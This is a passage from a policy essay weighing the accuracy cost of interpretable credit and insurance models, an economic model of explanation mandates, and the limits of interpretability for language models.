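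| Data set | Cases used for training | Factors constrained | Relative loss of AUC | Relative rise in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| German consumer credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

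These are small losses for consumer credit. The loss in the Taiwanese data would lower an AUC of 0.800 to about 0.791, and the loss in the two largest data sets would barely change it. The German test used only 300 borrowers, so none of its losses is distinguishable from zero.

On the Polish data, however, the constrained models' probabilities were much worse, and a measure of how well they picked out the few companies that went bankrupt fell by 14–16%. The worse probabilities would matter to a bank that used them to set interest rates or capital. Koklev links large performance losses to smaller data sets with many constraints, which fits the Polish case, but five data sets are too few to separate the effect of size from that of the constraints.

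The losses in predictive performance were also small partly because Koklev constrained so little. In the Lending Club data, five of the eight factors could still raise or lower the score. Koklev sensibly left factors alone when economic reasoning gave no clear direction, so the figures don't show how much performance would be lost if every factor were constrained.

Equifax tested its own product on real loans from Sabadell, a large Spanish bank, in a trial that the Bank of Spain supervised. The models predicted default within a year and were tested on later loans than those used to train them. Equifax's *NeuroDecision Technology and xAI for Credit Risk Management* (2023) reports how much each model improved on logistic regression.

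| Model | One-way constraints? | Improvement on logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | No | 3.5% |
| XGBoost | Yes | 2.6% |
| NeuroDecision | Yes | 2.0% |
| Neural network | No | 1.9% |
| Random forest | No | 1.3% |

Constraints removed about a quarter of XGBoost's advantage and did not hurt the neural network's performance. They also stopped some strange behaviour in the unconstrained models, where more days in default sometimes improved a borrower's score. The constrained version of XGBoost, which is free to use, beat the product that Equifax sells, but the whole gain over logistic regression was modest. Equifax explains that the bank's logistic model was already very good and that the most important variables had nearly linear effects. In that case, the bank could have kept its older model and lost very little.

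Equifax, which sells NeuroDecision, also says the product cut the share of consumers refused credit by 25% in a simulation while keeping risk within the bank's limits. That reduction is surprisingly large for a 2% gain in predictive power. The Bank of Spain, as quoted by Equifax, was more cautious, saying that constrained models "can represent an advantage" for lenders as an alternative to logistic models.

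Equifax's method also settles which comparison to use, by comparing each applicant with someone who has the best possible score. In a one-way model, every factor can then only lower the applicant's score, and the lender lists the largest reductions first. A regulator could require all lenders to use this comparison so that they couldn't pick whichever one suited them. In an unconstrained model, some factors can still raise the applicant's score relative to the best one.

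FICO is more conservative with its main credit score. It says it uses machine learning to learn about the data but not to set the score's final weights. Its paper *Can unconstrained AI/ML expand access to credit?* says that for people with very little credit history, the constraints needed for a sensible score cancel out any small gain in accuracy from machine learning. FICO's *Trusted AI* is much more favorable to constrained neural networks, saying they can match or beat the most carefully built scorecards and take far less time to develop. FICO sells both kinds of product, so both claims deserve less weight than Koklev's test.

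Lenders can respond to a duty to give reasons without changing the model. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) found that some limit a model's complexity from the start, some explain a complex model afterwards, and some do both. This suggests that the duty leads some lenders to redesign their models and others to use explanation tools. The study's funders included JPMorgan Chase and a Mastercard foundation, but FinRegLab has no scoring product of its own to promote.

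*Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021), an Equifax conference paper, criticizes one of those tools, the proxy model, which imitates the lender's neural network and supplies reasons for the network's decisions. The paper concludes that these reasons can be illogical and mislead consumers. Equifax sells the alternative, but the criticism is plausible because the reasons come from a model that didn't make the decision.

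How strictly a law defines interpretability will affect which response lenders choose. The loan formula that Blattner and colleagues limited to five variables lost nearly half of the boosted trees' predictive gain, while Koklev's one-way constraints usually lowered AUC by 1% or less. Requiring very short formulas therefore makes *r* high, and more lenders will look for a way around the law. If the law allows any model with one-way factors, *r* stays low, but people still can't follow the model.

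### Exploring with one model and filing another

An insurer could satisfy its regulator in a different way, by exploring its claims data with a complex model and then building and filing a simpler one. American insurers generally have to file their car and home insurance rates with state regulators and charge what they filed.

For example, an insurer's formula might start at $600 a year and multiply by 1.5 for a young driver and by 1.2 for a powerful car, so someone with both would pay $1,080. Boosted trees might show that young drivers in powerful cars cost the insurer much more than that. The insurer could then add a line to the formula that multiplies the premium by 1.28 for this combination, raising it to about $1,382. The regulator can read the new line, ask for the claims data behind it and object to it.

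This is real compliance, because the readable formula sets the price. The trees helped find the combination, which a clever actuary might have found without them. Other arrangements look similar on paper but are closer to surface compliance.

| What the insurer does with the complex model | Does the filed formula set the price? | What the regulator can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Uses it to find a combination, then adds that to the formula | Yes | The whole price |
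| Turns its output into a "risk score" and puts the score in the formula | Yes | Only the last step |
| Uses it to decide which applicants to accept | Yes | The price, but not the refusals |
| Charges what it predicts and files a formula that roughly agrees | No | Neither the price nor the reason for it |

Only the last row involves a filed model that the insurer doesn't use. A regulator could detect this fairly cheaply by recalculating the premiums on 1,000 policies from the filed formula. That test would miss the risk score, since the premiums would match the formula, and the refusals, since refused applicants have no premium to check.

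It is harder to establish how common each arrangement is. A filing shows an insurer's factors but not necessarily how the insurer found them, so counting filings wouldn't reveal how many began with a complex model. Researchers would also need insurers' development records, and would have to compare the filed formulas with what customers paid. Without that evidence, there is no good reason to assume surface compliance is either common or rare in insurance.

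FICO describes a version of the first arrangement in credit scoring. It fits a complex model to the data, then converts that model into a scorecard, or a set of scorecards for different groups of borrowers, on which it can impose legal and practical constraints. FICO says this loses little information and often produces a better scorecard than the traditional method. This is again a seller's claim, but it fits the results on FICO's home equity data, where careful preparation closed most of the accuracy gap between readable and unreadable models. If the method works as described, the firm keeps much of the complex model's accuracy and the regulator gets a model it can read.

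### When full explanations could hurt customers

The calculation at the start of this section covers only one firm. Competing firms also react to each other, and some economists think this could make a duty to explain everything backfire. *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) models two firms that sell an AI-based product, such as a loan. Each firm chooses its product's quality and price, and customers differ in how much they value quality and in what kind of explanation suits them.

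A customer's benefit from buying is

*V* + θ*q* − price − *t*(1 − ξ)*d*.

*V* is the basic value of the product, *q* is its quality and θ is how much this customer cares about quality. The last term is the customer's annoyance at a poor explanation. It grows with *d*, the distance between the explanation the customer wants and the kind the firm offers, and with *t*, how much customers mind that distance. It shrinks as the level of explanation, ξ, rises from 0 to 1, and disappears at 1. Both firms' explanations then suit everyone equally well.

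That removes one of the few differences between the firms. If they also offer the same quality, customers buy from the cheaper one, and each firm keeps cutting its price to win them. The table shows what the model's equations imply when the two firms use different explanation methods, with *t* and the cost of quality, β, both set to 1.

| Required level of explanation | Price | Each firm's profit |
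|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.493 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.243 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.043 |
| 100% | 0.00 | −0.007 |

If the law requires an explanation level of 100%, neither firm can recover what it spent on quality, so both leave the market and customers have nothing to buy. Below 100%, more explanation makes customers better off, because they pay less and get explanations that suit them. With these numbers, the firms would choose a level of about 97% even without a law, so the mandate requires only about 3 percentage points more.

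When firms in the model use the same explanation method, a very high requirement can leave them with no stable combination of prices and qualities. Mohammadi and colleagues count this as a way everyone may be worse off, but it is weaker evidence of harm, because a model without a stable outcome doesn't predict what customers will get.

The paper's results weigh less against regulation than its title suggests. A mandate set at the right level generally leaves society at least as well off as letting firms choose whether to offer that level, though it brings no extra benefit when customers care mostly about quality. The danger is in requiring full explanation in markets where customers care a lot about how well the explanation suits them.

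*Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2025), published in revised form in *Marketing Science*, models a policymaker who maximises the benefit to consumers rather than to consumers and firms together. In this model, flexible rules do better than either full transparency or no regulation. Davis, in *Tepper School Study Finds Limited Explanations in AI Might Benefit Consumers*, describes the setting as insurance and reports the researchers' comment that customers may prefer partial explanations if these lead firms to offer better products. The result is theoretical and assumes two insurers, and real insurers might compete on service or reputation instead.

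Several assumptions limit what we can learn from the 2022 model about opacity triggers. The model assumes that explanations cost firms nothing and don't reduce accuracy, so *r* is in effect zero. Mohammadi and colleagues defend this by citing Rudin's argument that readable models work as well as opaque ones on structured data, and by pointing out that tools such as SHAP are free. But these tools produce post-hoc explanations, which may not reflect how the system reached its output, and the model treats every explanation as informative. The model also leaves out trade secrets and customers who game the system.

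The model therefore bears on how much a firm should have to tell its customers, and has little bearing on whether firms should use AI systems that people can follow. Even on disclosure, few of the laws discussed here come close to the level at which the model predicts problems. An American refusal notice, for instance, has to give only the principal reasons.

### Language models

The developer of a general-purpose language model has no readable substitute to switch to, so the option that costs *r* is unavailable. With the earlier figures, the developer can either adopt superficial legibility at a cost of 1 + 20*p* or stay opaque at a cost of *s*. Pretending is cheaper while the chance of detection is below 15% if *s* is 4, or below 45% if *s* is 10. A harsher category would then only encourage more pretence or drive the product off the market.

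Language models also make it unusually easy for a firm to fake transparency, because they will write a fluent explanation of any answer on request, and a regulator will struggle to notice what the explanation leaves out.

Some researchers are trying to build interpretability into neural networks from the start. Orgad and colleagues describe concept bottleneck models, which put concepts chosen by people between the input and the output. A hospital might use this design to decide from patients' discharge letters which of them to call back. The network would score each letter for "fever", "recent surgery" and "lives alone", and a short formula would turn those scores into a decision. If the network wrongly recorded a fever, a nurse could correct that score and see whether the decision changed.

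The nurse still couldn't follow how the network got from the letter to "fever", but could check "fever" against the letter, which is usually enough. The design needs a fairly short list of concepts that covers everything relevant to the decision. A hospital could probably write such a list for decisions about calling patients back, but nobody could write one for an assistant that both drafts letters and answers questions about epilepsy.

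Developers might make general models more interpretable without a legal requirement if doing so helped them build better products. Orgad and colleagues give some encouraging examples. In one robotics project, researchers identified which training demonstrations were harming performance and matched the best results in the field with 33% of the original data. Anthropic has also examined a Claude model's internal activity as part of a safety audit.

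Interpretability methods help developers more than users, and they often work less well than simpler ones. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark in which rewording the instructions or training the model further often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. A company that only wants its assistant to stop recommending a drug will use the cheaper method, which leaves the model as opaque as before. Much of the research also studies how a model picks a single next word, while a real answer may contain hundreds.

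Researchers also have weak incentives to make interpretability useful in practice. Orgad and colleagues complain that a new method alone can get an interpretability paper into a journal or conference, while reviewers may dismiss practical demonstrations as "merely engineering". Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to making the field useful, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who faulted them for not being useful enough in practice. An opacity trigger would do little to change what academics publish, although a legislature could fund practical research directly.

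For narrow decisions, a law could still create a useful incentive by classifying systems according to how a firm uses the language model. A lender could use a language model to extract income, rent and missed payments from an applicant's bank statements, then feed those figures into an ordinary scorecard. The applicant could check the figures and the scorecard's points without understanding the language model. If the law put this arrangement in the lighter category, and put systems where the language model decides by itself in the stricter category, lenders would again have a choice between the two. They could also measure *r* by testing both arrangements on the same past loans.
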